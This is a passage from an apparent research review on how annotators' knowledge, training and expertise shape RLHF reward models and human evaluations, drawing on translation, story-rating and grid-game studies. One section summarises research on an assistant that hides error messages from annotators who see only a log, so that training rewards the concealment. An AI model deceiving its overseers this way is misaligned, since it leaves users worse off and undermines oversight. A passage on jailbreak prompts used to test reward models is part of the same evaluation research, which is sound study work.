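| Trained people | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Poor |
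| Trained people | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Trained people, then changed the game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| Reworded the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |

Displaying the numbers had a large effect, but developers can't do it in practice, because they would need to know the true rewards already and would then have no reason to ask annotators. People also don't always follow the numbers. In a small robotics study described in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each segment's return above the animation, as a reference for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower return, because a robot can score well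 while looking clumsy or indirect.

Training is more practical, and it clearly changed people's choices within the same game. But some of the effect may come from the question rather than the training, because the trained groups answered a different question from the control group. People trained in partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred.

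### Why partial-return training failed

People trained in partial return did what the researchers had taught them, but the rewards learned from their choices were poor, mainly because of the pairs they judged. When two segments have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move doesn't change the difference between their total rewards. It is therefore impossible to tell from the choices whether a move loses 1 point or earns 1. This matters because the vehicle should hurry to the goal if moving loses points, but drive around forever if moving earns them.

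Pairs in which one vehicle reaches the end early can settle the question, because the segments then differ in length. The researchers carefully selected such pairs for the first experiment, but for the second they mostly sampled segments at random, to be more realistic. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one vehicle reached the goal early, the learned rewards improved for every group. So even annotators who understand exactly how the algorithm will interpret their choices can give it too little information if the developer shows them the wrong pairs.

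Participants trained in partial return also had doubts about the rule. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave an average of 4.2 for how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better. Those trained in regret gave their own rule 6.3. The first group was partly reporting a calculation rather than an opinion. This is harmless if a developer only wants to recover known point values, but developers usually ask people for feedback to find out what those people value.

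### The new game and the new questions

The spaceship game is the closest of these tests to real annotation, since developers would have to train people on one task and then collect their feedback on another whose correct rewards nobody knows. Partial-return training carried over well, but regret training had no effect on people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and participants had two games to learn. The regret group reported more difficulty concentrating than the partial-return group, but both ratings were low (2.4 against 1.2, on a scale where 7 was very difficult). A more important reason may be that the untrained group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which left less to teach.

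The learned rewards improved after regret training even though the choices fitted regret no better, which is odd. With ten people in each group, the improvement could come from chance differences between the sets of choices. The researchers judged it by comparing curves, without a statistical test. Their tests of the choices treated each choice as independent, although each person made about 50, which makes the evidence look stronger than ten people per group can provide.

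Many participants also failed the comprehension checks, and the researchers replaced them. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the game, but the final groups were no longer quite the ones that random assignment had created.

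Rewording the question takes almost no effort, and asking about immediate outcomes moved people about 10 points toward partial return. Asking about decision-making made no clear difference. A follow-up added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In that follow-up, the wording "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people weigh where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices toward regret. Developers who reword a question should therefore check that annotators understood it as intended.

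A developer might want both kinds of judgment. With a lottery ticket, for example, partial return captures that winning is better than losing, while regret captures that buying the ticket was a poor decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate datasets for the two. Annotators who rate medical advice after seeing what happened to the patient could also judge either the outcome or the advice, and a developer could tell them which to judge.

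### When the reward model lacks what annotators knew

Even when annotators interpret the question correctly, their answers may depend on information that the reward model never receives, such as their income, mood or instructions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information hidden context.

Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, aid for students from low-income families. Suppose that mentioning the grant wastes the time of the 80% who are wealthy, a loss of 1 point of benefit each, and gives the other 20% a gain of 10 points each. The average benefit of mentioning it is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 points. But 80% of the comparisons will favour leaving it out, so the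 reward model will learn to give higher scores to answers that omit it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that a standard reward model trained on such pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn at random and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Borda count ignores how much each person gains or loses. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

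The ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context only adds noise that is independent and equally distributed for every answer, and the noise isn't too unusual. Occasional carelessness might fit that description. A difference in what annotators know usually won't, because it affects some answers far more than others. If half the annotators learn that a chatbot is for worried parents, their judgments will change on the fever question but hardly at all on a question about film titles.

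This is a reason to give all annotators the same information, or at least to record what each one was told and include that record in the reward model's input.

The theorem also implies a danger in explaining the algorithm too well. Suppose five annotators compare three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 80%. B averages 70%, so A comes first. If the two who favour B pretend that C is better than A, A's average falls to 60% and B comes first. Someone who knows how the reward model combines judgments, and roughly what the others think, can therefore gain influence by lying. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether annotators do this. A crowdworker who sees a few random pairs would have little power to change the result this way, but an organised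 group that cared about it might succeed.

They did test how hidden context affects language-model reward models, using a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged some of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and the rest by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each part and one on both, without labels showing which criterion applied. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

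| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness judgments | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness judgments | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last reward model learned a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, and the researchers used a value near the bottom of the range as the answer's score. A harmful but helpful answer has a wide range because the two groups of annotators judged it differently, so it gets a low score. This method roughly halved the error with a small loss in helpfulness. The researchers did not train chatbots with these reward models, so it is uncertain how much safer the resulting chatbots would be.

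The annotators in this dataset knew which criterion they were applying. That information was lost when the two sets of comparisons were merged, and explaining more to the annotators could not have prevented the loss.

### When annotators see only the log

The annotator can also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical assistant that installs software while the annotator sees only a log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. An annotator who sees a log with no errors has to guess whether everything went well, and RLHF will reinforce whatever looks best given that guess.

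The paper measures two kinds of mistake. Overestimation is how much better a piece of behaviour looks than it is, and underestimation is how much worse it looks. Averaged over everything the assistant does:

Overestimation − underestimation = apparent value − true value

Suppose honest work is worth 6 points and looks like 6, while hiding errors is worth 3 but looks like 7. Training will favour hiding errors, and overestimation will rise from 0 to 4. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Now suppose quiet, successful work is worth 6 but looks like 4, because a short log might mean the assistant did nothing. Adding a long, tedious log lowers the work's value to 5 but makes it look like 5. Training will favour the long log, which removes the underestimation but leaves the user worse off. The researchers call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends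 a whole hour with a supervisor describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

Their main theorem is that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best possible, that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The chosen behaviour looks at least as good as the best behaviour but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than for the best behaviour. By the equation, this can happen only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, that the same events always produce the same log, and that annotators choose by the logistic formula based on what they believe happened. It also assumes that the algorithm treats annotators as if they had seen everything.

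Annotators who are too trusting reward hidden errors, so warning them that the assistant can hide errors should help. But the warning could make them too suspicious, and annotators who are too suspicious reward padded logs. They need an accurate idea of how often the assistant has hidden a failure when a log looks clean, which a general warning to be sceptical doesn't provide.

Lang and colleagues also prove that an ideal evaluator who knows exactly how the assistant behaves will judge it correctly on average, even from an incomplete log. For example, an evaluator who knows that the assistant hides errors in a third of its jobs can discount clean logs by the right amount. This is a rare theoretical argument for explaining the system itself to annotators, but it requires them to know the system's exact behaviour and reason perfectly about probabilities. Training also keeps changing the system,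 so an accurate description may become outdated.

Sometimes no instruction to annotators can help. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has three options. The third is best, but it looks exactly like the second when it works and occasionally ends in the same result as the first. If annotators favour the look that the second and third share, the assistant will learn to choose the second, which produces that look every time. If they favour the look of the first, it will learn to choose the first. Neither preference leads it to the third, so only showing annotators more would solve the problem.

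A different remedy is to give the algorithm information about what annotators could see and what they probably believed about the rest. In four small simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three, while ordinary RLHF failed in all four. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory did not predict it. The annotator was also simulated, so the algorithm could be given its exact beliefs. Real annotators' beliefs would have to be estimated, and giving everyone the same briefing might make that easier.

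### Teaching a literal learner

People who know they are training a system may try to teach it instead of simply reporting their preferences. Participants in the ultimatum game seem to have done something like this when they rejected more unfair offers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens when the algorithm doesn't account for such teaching.

In their example, a robot watches a person to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. When it is, someone who just wants to get across may take the grass or the pavement, but someone teaching the robot will take the grass to show that it is fine. If the person takes the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person just wants to get across, concludes only that the grass may be forbidden. A robot that assumes the person is teaching is much surer that it is forbidden, because a teacher would have used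 the grass if it were allowed. That extra confidence is unjustified if the person wasn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four combinations always rank as follows, though neighbouring ones can tie:

1. The person teaches, and the robot expects teaching.
2. The person teaches, but the robot takes them literally.
3. The person acts normally, and the robot takes them literally.
4. The person acts normally, but the robot expects teaching.

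The proof mainly assumes that the robot makes the best possible use of what it expects from the person, and that people who teach a robot that takes them literally do at least as well as people who act normally. The robot and the person must also have the same goal. Under these conditions, telling people that they are teaching can't make the result worse as long as the robot keeps taking them literally. The risk lies in designing the algorithm for teachers and then not telling people to teach.

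To test this, Milli and Dragan reanalysed an experiment in which 60 Mechanical Turk workers moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some workers earned points only from their own route, while others also earned what a second person scored after learning from it. An algorithm then tried to infer from each route which colours were safe. As predicted, it did worst when it assumed that people were teaching and they weren't. But even when people were trying to teach, that assumption gave no advantage, and the literal version, which assumed they were just playing, did slightly better. Only 70% of the would-be teachers behaved more like the model of a teacher than like the model of someone just playing, which explains only part of the result.

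These participants gave demonstrations rather than comparisons, and they thought they were teaching a person. The proof's assumption that teaching doesn't make things worse is also less likely to hold in annotation. For example, an annotator who finds a chatbot too wordy may choose the shorter answer every time to make the point, even when the longer one is better. A reward model trained to treat each choice as a judgment of which answer is better will learn to favor brevity over accuracy. Developers who tell annotators that they are training a model should probably also tell them to choose the better answer in each pair and to put general complaints in a comment.

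### What this means for chatbots

Little of this work has used language models. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied grid games, Lang and colleagues simulated their evaluator, and Milli and Dragan used routes across tiles. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained language-model reward models, but they used existing judgments and did not change what any annotator knew.

One reason is that the difference between partial return and regret mostly disappears when annotators compare single, complete answers, as they usually do for chatbots, but it returns when they judge part of a longer exchange. If a parent asks how to treat a baby's fever, one chatbot might give general advice immediately and another might first ask how old the baby is. An annotator who judges what the parent has received so far will prefer the advice, while one who judges the chatbot's decision may prefer the question, because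 it makes a safe answer possible. "Which reply is better?" doesn't specify which judgment to make. Annotators face the same ambiguity when they judge systems that carry out long tasks in many steps.

Chatbot annotators may also be harder to teach a rule for choosing than players of the delivery game, who had fixed point values to apply. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their preferences, which suggests that some had no firm preference. The paper recommends having annotators settle on explicit criteria before they choose, which resembles the training in the delivery game. It also found that reward models trained on the resulting unstable labels showed no visible change in standard performance measures. A developer who trained annotators and checked only those measures might not be able to tell whether the training had helped.

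## Comparisons of domain experts with crowdworkers

A developer can hire people who already know the subject instead of teaching annotators what they need to know. Several research groups have had domain experts and less expert annotators judge the same items, and the experts usually do better. But the two groups also tend to differ in other ways, such as how much practice they get, how long they spend on an item and how much of the surrounding text they see. Translation researchers have done the most to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of expertise.

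### When several non-experts match an expert

On simple tasks, crowdworkers can replace experts if enough of them label each item. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already completed. In one task, workers rated how strongly each of 100 news headlines expressed six emotions, and how positive or negative it was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost $2 in total. Six experts had rated the same headlines. A typical expert's ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with the other experts' ratings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship), while a typical worker's had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts'. Averaging four workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.61, and averaging ten workers' ratings raised it to 0.69.

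The number of workers needed to match an expert varied by emotion: two were enough for anger and nine for surprise, but ten were too few for fear. In another task, workers decided whether the word "president" in a passage meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. The majority of workers disagreed with the experts' answer key on only one of 177 passages, and the key was wrong on that one.

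Condorcet's jury theorem explains why pooling judgments can work. If five people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But pooling makes the result worse when an item misleads most people. If each of the five has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16% of the time. Anyone who reads English can recognise an angry headline, and mistakes about it are mostly individual. Laypeople who rate the friendly answer about a baby's fever are likely to make the same mistake, because few of them know the rule about very young babies.

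### A claim of human parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system translated news as well as professional translators did. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored single sentences, shown in random order, from 0 to 100. The researchers defined parity as no significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations.

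This definition makes parity easier to reach when the annotators are worse. Suppose annotators compare 200 pairs of translations, one human and one machine in each. The difference is statistically significant only if at least about 58% of the verdicts favour one side. If careful annotators prefer the human translation 62% of the time, the human translation is rated significantly better. If half the verdicts are guesses, the expected share falls to 56%, which is below the threshold, so the same machine achieves parity.

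Soon after Microsoft released its data, two groups of researchers re-examined the claim, one by varying the context that annotators saw and the other by varying the annotators' expertise.

### Sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators, so expertise stayed the same while the context changed. The translators averaged 13.7 years of experience and earned about $189 each for judging 55 articles and 120 separate sentences. They chose between a professional's translation and Microsoft's machine translation without knowing which was which. Half saw the Chinese original and judged which translation expressed its meaning better. The others saw only the translations and judged which was better English.

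| What the translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

When the professionals judged single sentences on meaning, they showed no significant preference and, if anything, leaned toward the machine translation. Expertise alone would therefore not have overturned this part of Microsoft's claim. But professionals who read the whole article significantly preferred the human translation.

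In one article about a phone app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine translation used three names, "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". An annotator who sees only one sentence of the article has little reason to object to the name in it, even with years of experience.

Each article verdict also covers about eight sentences, so small advantages could add up. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the verdicts on single sentences leaned the other way. Still, one serious error can outweigh several small advantages. The study was also small. Its article verdicts on meaning came from four translators, and its sentence verdicts on meaning came from two after the researchers discarded some ratings because the translators had also read the articles those sentences came from.

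### Professional translators and language researchers

In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) gave all evaluators the same context but varied their expertise. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers ranked three translations of each Chinese sentence: one by a professional translator, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google's public service. They worked through the articles in order and could see the source sentences before and after the current one.

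The study converted the rankings into a score for each translation. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 2.25 and Microsoft's 1.20 in the professionals' rankings, a clear difference. In the researchers' rankings, they scored 1.32 and 0.94, a difference that was not statistically significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more than the researchers did, with a kappa of 0.25 compared with 0.13.

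Only five people took part, so individual differences could explain much of this. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker and may have noticed awkward English more readily. The researchers were less expert in translation, but because they study language technology, they presumably knew more than most translators about how translation systems work and what researchers do with the ratings. If that knowledge could replace translation skill, they should have been good at finding the machine's mistakes, but they distinguished the human translation from the machine's less clearly than the professionals did.

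The choice of texts also mattered. Half the Chinese sentences in Microsoft's test had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On these sentences, Microsoft's translation scored slightly but not significantly higher than the human one.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, combined the two lines of work and counted errors. A bilingual member of the team examined translations of 150 sentences without knowing how each was produced, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's and 81 of the professional's. This supports the professional translators' preference by a different method, although only one person did the counting. A second professional translation, which an editor had revised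 heavily to read smoothly, had errors in 103 sentences. When judging meaning, translators did not significantly prefer this second translation to the machine's, so whether the machine had reached the human level depended partly on which human translation it was compared with.

The 2020 paper recommends that evaluators hire professional translators and show them whole documents. The annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs the field's main competition, had already started using only original texts and letting raters see the surrounding document in 2019. Neither change concerned who the raters were. In 2018, a system translating from English into Czech had beaten the human translation. Under the new procedure, the human translation was significantly better than the same system's.

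### Scores and marked errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), a much larger study, compared crowdworkers' and professional translators' ratings of translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups rated ten German translations of each of 1,418 English passages and ten English translations of each of 2,000 Chinese passages. Most of the translations came from machines and some from people. All raters could scroll through the rest of the document.

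A separate group of professionals marked each error instead of giving an overall score. Each major error added 5 points to a passage's score, each minor error added 1, and each minor punctuation error added 0.1, so lower scores were better. A passage with one mistranslated phrase, one awkward phrase and one misplaced comma would score 6.1. A passage too garbled to analyse scored 25.

The table shows how several translations ranked under each method. Researchers and translators produced the conference's own ratings of translations into German. For translations into English, the conference used crowdworkers, who compared each translation with a human one and did not use the Chinese original.

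| Translation | Conference ratings | Crowdworkers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into German, first human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Into German, second human | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Into German, human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Into German, best machine | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Into English, first human | Not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Into English, second human | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |
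| Into English, a machine called THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first for Chinese and one of the human translations seventh. One of the human translations into German was a paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers favour literal translations, which are easier to check against the original, while professionals can recognise that a freer version is also correct.

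Crowdworkers' scores also differed less between translations. For translations into German, their average scores ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16, a range four times as wide.

The two groups used the same scale and had the same access to context, but three professionals rated each passage, compared with one crowdworker. With well over a thousand passages, averaging should remove most of the random error, so the extra ratings probably don't explain the different rankings. Practice might explain more. Six professionals shared the German work and gave about 7,000 ratings each, while 276 crowdworkers averaged about 50. Each professional also saw all ten translations of the same documents, which makes it easier to learn what a good translation looks like.

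The study also relates to the earlier experiments on instructions. Professionals given a short description of the scale ranked the systems almost exactly as professionals given detailed error categories did, so the categories added little to experts' rankings of the systems. The two methods agreed only moderately on individual passages, so the categories may matter more when a developer needs to know what is wrong with a particular output. Nobody asked crowdworkers to mark errors, so it is unknown how much the categories would have helped them.

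Freitag and colleagues treat the professionals' error marking as the standard, which favours other professionals. They used separate people for the two tasks, but translators may share tastes that ordinary readers don't. Even so, most of the automatic measures in the conference's competition came closer to the error-based ranking than the conference's human ratings did. This should worry anyone who buys inexpert ratings, because by that standard a developer would have learned more from software than from those annotators.

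### Teachers and crowdworkers reading stories

The same question arises with creative writing, where there is no original text to check against. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, collected 200 short stories by people and 200 by GPT-2, an early language model whose stories often became incoherent. Three English teachers rated all of them from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Crowdworkers from English-speaking countries with good approval records answered the same questions in the same interface.

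Each pair of numbers in the table gives the average rating for human stories, then for GPT-2's. The first row has a range because three separate groups of crowdworkers rated the human stories on different days.

| Who rated the stories | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who saw one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 / 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 / 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 / 3.42 |
| Crowdworkers who saw both kinds side by side | 3.83 / 3.39 | 3.49 / 2.70 | 3.48 / 2.99 |
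| Teachers | 4.38 / 3.73 | 3.82 / 2.54 | 3.69 / 2.96 |

Crowdworkers who saw only one kind of story hardly distinguished GPT-2 from human writers. The teachers easily told them apart on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 was just as good. Three other teachers, hired through a freelance website, gave similar results.

But expertise explains only part of the difference. When crowdworkers rated a human story and a GPT-2 story together, the gap between their ratings of the two rose to 60–70% of the teachers' gap on all three qualities. Rating the stories together gave them a comparison without adding to their knowledge of literature. The teachers had a comparison too, because they had finished the 200 human stories a week before they began on GPT-2's. The teachers also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a scale, whereas most crowdworkers rated only one or two.

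The teachers and crowdworkers also differed in how much attention they paid. The teachers spent about 70 seconds on a human story and 87 seconds on one by GPT-2. On average, about 42% of the crowdworkers' ratings came from people who typically took less than 40 seconds, and the researchers doubt that anyone could read a story and judge four qualities in much less. Better pay probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the teachers cost only about 30% more for the same number of ratings. The researchers report the effect of removing the hurried workers for only one group, in which the average coherence score of human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33 and likability fell slightly.

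*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, suggests why the early success of crowdwork did not last. According to work it cites, crowdworkers tend to judge the form of a text more than its content. They can rate some qualities adequately but have great difficulty judging usefulness and needless repetition. Form was a good guide to quality when machines still wrote clumsy sentences. As the writing improved, the remaining faults became harder to see, so some researchers moved to experts.

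The same happened in translation. Läubli and colleagues point out that the studies supporting crowdwork for translation tested older and weaker systems. Some also compared crowdworkers with "experts" who developed translation software and were usually not translators. Current chatbots write far better than GPT-2, so their errors are more likely to be in content. Consistent with this, laypeople in experiments by Shekar and colleagues trusted inaccurate medical answers about as much as doctors' answers.

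### Expertise from living somewhere

Some expertise comes from experience instead of professional training. Sap and colleagues found that telling people about a tweet's dialect changed how offensive they thought the tweet was, but they had no labels from people who used the dialect. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) come closer to comparing such labels with other people's in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*. They wanted to understand what leads to violence, and were building a system to detect signs of aggression, loss and substance use in posts by young people in Chicago with ties to gangs.

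Two Black residents of the city and two graduate students in social work labelled the same 1,851 posts that contained images. One resident was a community member in his early twenties, and the other was an outreach worker at a violence-prevention organisation. Both groups learned the purpose of the project. The students also had lessons on local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing 20 of the users online, and received feedback on 100 practice posts. The residents learned how to use the software but received no definitions of the three labels, because the researchers wanted to learn from them what the labels should mean.

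| Whose labels are compared | Aggression (correlation) | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| The two residents | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students with residents | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The students had more training and explanation than the residents, but they rarely agreed on which posts showed aggression. The residents, who were given no definition of aggression, agreed much more often. On loss, the students agreed with one another more than the residents did, and the two groups' labels matched closely. Local knowledge seems to have mattered mainly for aggression, the label that depended most on local signs.

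In interviews, the residents explained what they had recognised. Making a gang's hand sign upwards expresses loyalty to that gang, while making it downwards expresses contempt. One picture included a handmade card of a kind that people make in prison and send home, so one resident labelled the post as loss. A drawing of several faces showed local rappers who had been killed. A developer could add these facts to an instruction sheet, but only after someone from the area had pointed them out.

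Each group had only two people, so the correlations may reflect these four individuals more than the kinds of knowledge they had. The residents worked quickly, finishing on average within 48 hours of receiving the data, and admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by mistake. In interviews about 60 posts on which annotators had disagreed, the researchers asked the residents to explain their own labels, which may have made those labels seem better founded than they were. The study had no independent record of what the people who wrote the posts had meant.

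### Experts who disagree and learn

Experts did not agree closely with one another in any of these studies. Professional translators had a kappa of about 0.25 when they ranked translations. The teachers' agreement on coherence, by a similar measure, was only 0.14 for human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's.

To learn why the teachers disagreed, Karpinska and colleagues asked two of them to reconsider 60 ratings on which they had differed most. In about a fifth of the cases, one of the teachers no longer agreed with their own first rating. Other disputes arose from gaps in general knowledge or from disagreement over whether slang that suited the story counted as bad grammar. The two teachers settled 80% of the cases after discussion, and the rest remained because they differed in how strict they were.

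The translators who marked errors also varied in strictness. For Chinese, the strictest found 26% more error points than average, and the most lenient found 29% fewer, although they had similar amounts of output from each system. These differences do little harm when every annotator judges all the systems, because a strict annotator lowers every system's score. They matter more when an answer must pass a fixed standard and only one expert judges it, as in the medical study by Draelos and colleagues.

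Expertise can also change during the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar et al., 2026) studied 25 people who looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-written dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were psychologists or communication experts. The other fifteen were teachers, parents and adolescents, whom the researchers classed as non-experts. All had training in the definitions. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

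The second time, people were faster (5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6) and more confident. The experts listed more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.3 per dialogue instead of 2.3, while the non-experts stayed at about 2.5. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.38 to 0.41, on a scale similar to kappa, and remained at 0.29 among the non-experts. Experts seem to have gained more from practice, perhaps because they could relate it to concepts they already knew.

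It is less certain that the labels became more accurate, because the study had no correct answers to check them against. The researchers therefore tested whether a language model learned better from the later labels. They gave it 30 labelled dialogues as examples and had it label new ones. They then divided the number of techniques that both the model and the annotators listed by the number that either listed. This score rose from 0.521 with the first labels to 0.536 with the later ones.

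This is a small improvement, and the test may have favoured the later labels. The same annotators had labelled the new dialogues between the two rounds. If they had settled into shared habits by then, their later labels would match the labels on the new dialogues better even if the habits were wrong. The annotators had also attended a question-and-answer session after the first round, so practice was not the only change. They found the second round more demanding and rated their own performance lower. Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing awareness of mistakes, but the annotators may just have been tired after more than 200 dialogues.

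The choice of which group to call experts is debatable. Adolescents are the targets of the influence in these dialogues, so they would have some claim to be the experts by the standard that Patton and colleagues applied in Chicago. A fifteen-year-old may know better than a psychologist whether a message would work, even though the psychologist can name the technique it uses.

### Knowing the subject and knowing the system

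Domain experts may know nothing about the system whose outputs they judge. The teachers who read GPT-2's stories did not know that a machine had written them. They found coherence the hardest quality to rate, partly because they spent time trying to work out what the author had meant by strange passages. Their expertise included the habit of looking for a writer's purpose, which slowed them down here because no one had intended those passages. Telling them the source might have saved this time, but it might also have lowered their ratings of good passages.

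None of these comparisons described the deployed system to some experts but not to others. The language-technology researchers in the translation study are the closest example of people who know the system but lack professional translation skill. Their results suggest that knowing the system can't replace that skill, but they don't show whether a professional translator would judge better after learning how the system works or who will use it.

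Freitag's method offers a partial way around the problem, because annotators record the errors and the developer decides afterwards how much each kind matters. Suppose one translation has a single major error and another has three minor ones. If a major error counts for 5 points, the second translation is better, by 3 points to 5. If it counts for 2, the first is better. A developer could choose the first setting for an app that has to get the meaning across and the second for one that has to read smoothly, without asking the translators to do anything again. (The researchers themselves chose 5 because it ranked the systems most consistently, not with a particular use in mind.)

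The translators still had to decide which errors were major, and this can depend on how the translation will be used. Many versions of the method also have a category for critical errors. Freitag and colleagues left it out because what counts as critical often depends on the context, and their translations weren't intended for any particular reader. A wrong number may be an ordinary mistake in a news story about a festival but a dangerous one in the instructions for a medicine, and a translator who sees only the sentence may not know which it comes from.

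## What developers' own records show

In their papers on RLHF, companies that train chatbots describe the instructions they gave annotators, how often annotators agreed and how the trained models behaved. None of the companies compared its annotators with a less informed group, and the models, tasks and hiring changed from one project to the next along with the briefing. The records can therefore show how a briefing went wrong, but not how much a better one would have helped. The four early projects described here date from 2019 to 2022 and used models far weaker than today's.

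### Annotators who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Annotators from Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the main models learned from 60,000 such choices.

The written instructions were only a few lines long. They defined a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 examples of their own choices. Scale taught the task to a few trusted annotators, then used questions on which they agreed to test the freelancers who did most of the work. Most annotators therefore learned what the researchers wanted indirectly, through Scale and the trusted annotators.

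The trained models copied whole sentences into their summaries 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Annotators preferred these summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They preferred an even cruder summary, the first three sentences of the text, to the trained model's by 55% to 45% on posts and 60% to 40% on news.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind of text from each model. They found that 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. If this explanation is complete, the annotators followed the instructions. But it doesn't explain why they preferred copied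 sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers therefore also suspect that annotators took a shortcut, because checking whether a sentence appears in the text is much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is faithful to it.

With four options, two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time. On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another 61% of the time, annotators with one another 46%, and annotators with researchers 38%. (These figures come from the paper's table, but its main text gives 46% as the rate for annotators with researchers.) Annotators who shared a shortcut would agree with each other more than with the researchers, as they did here, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the difference.

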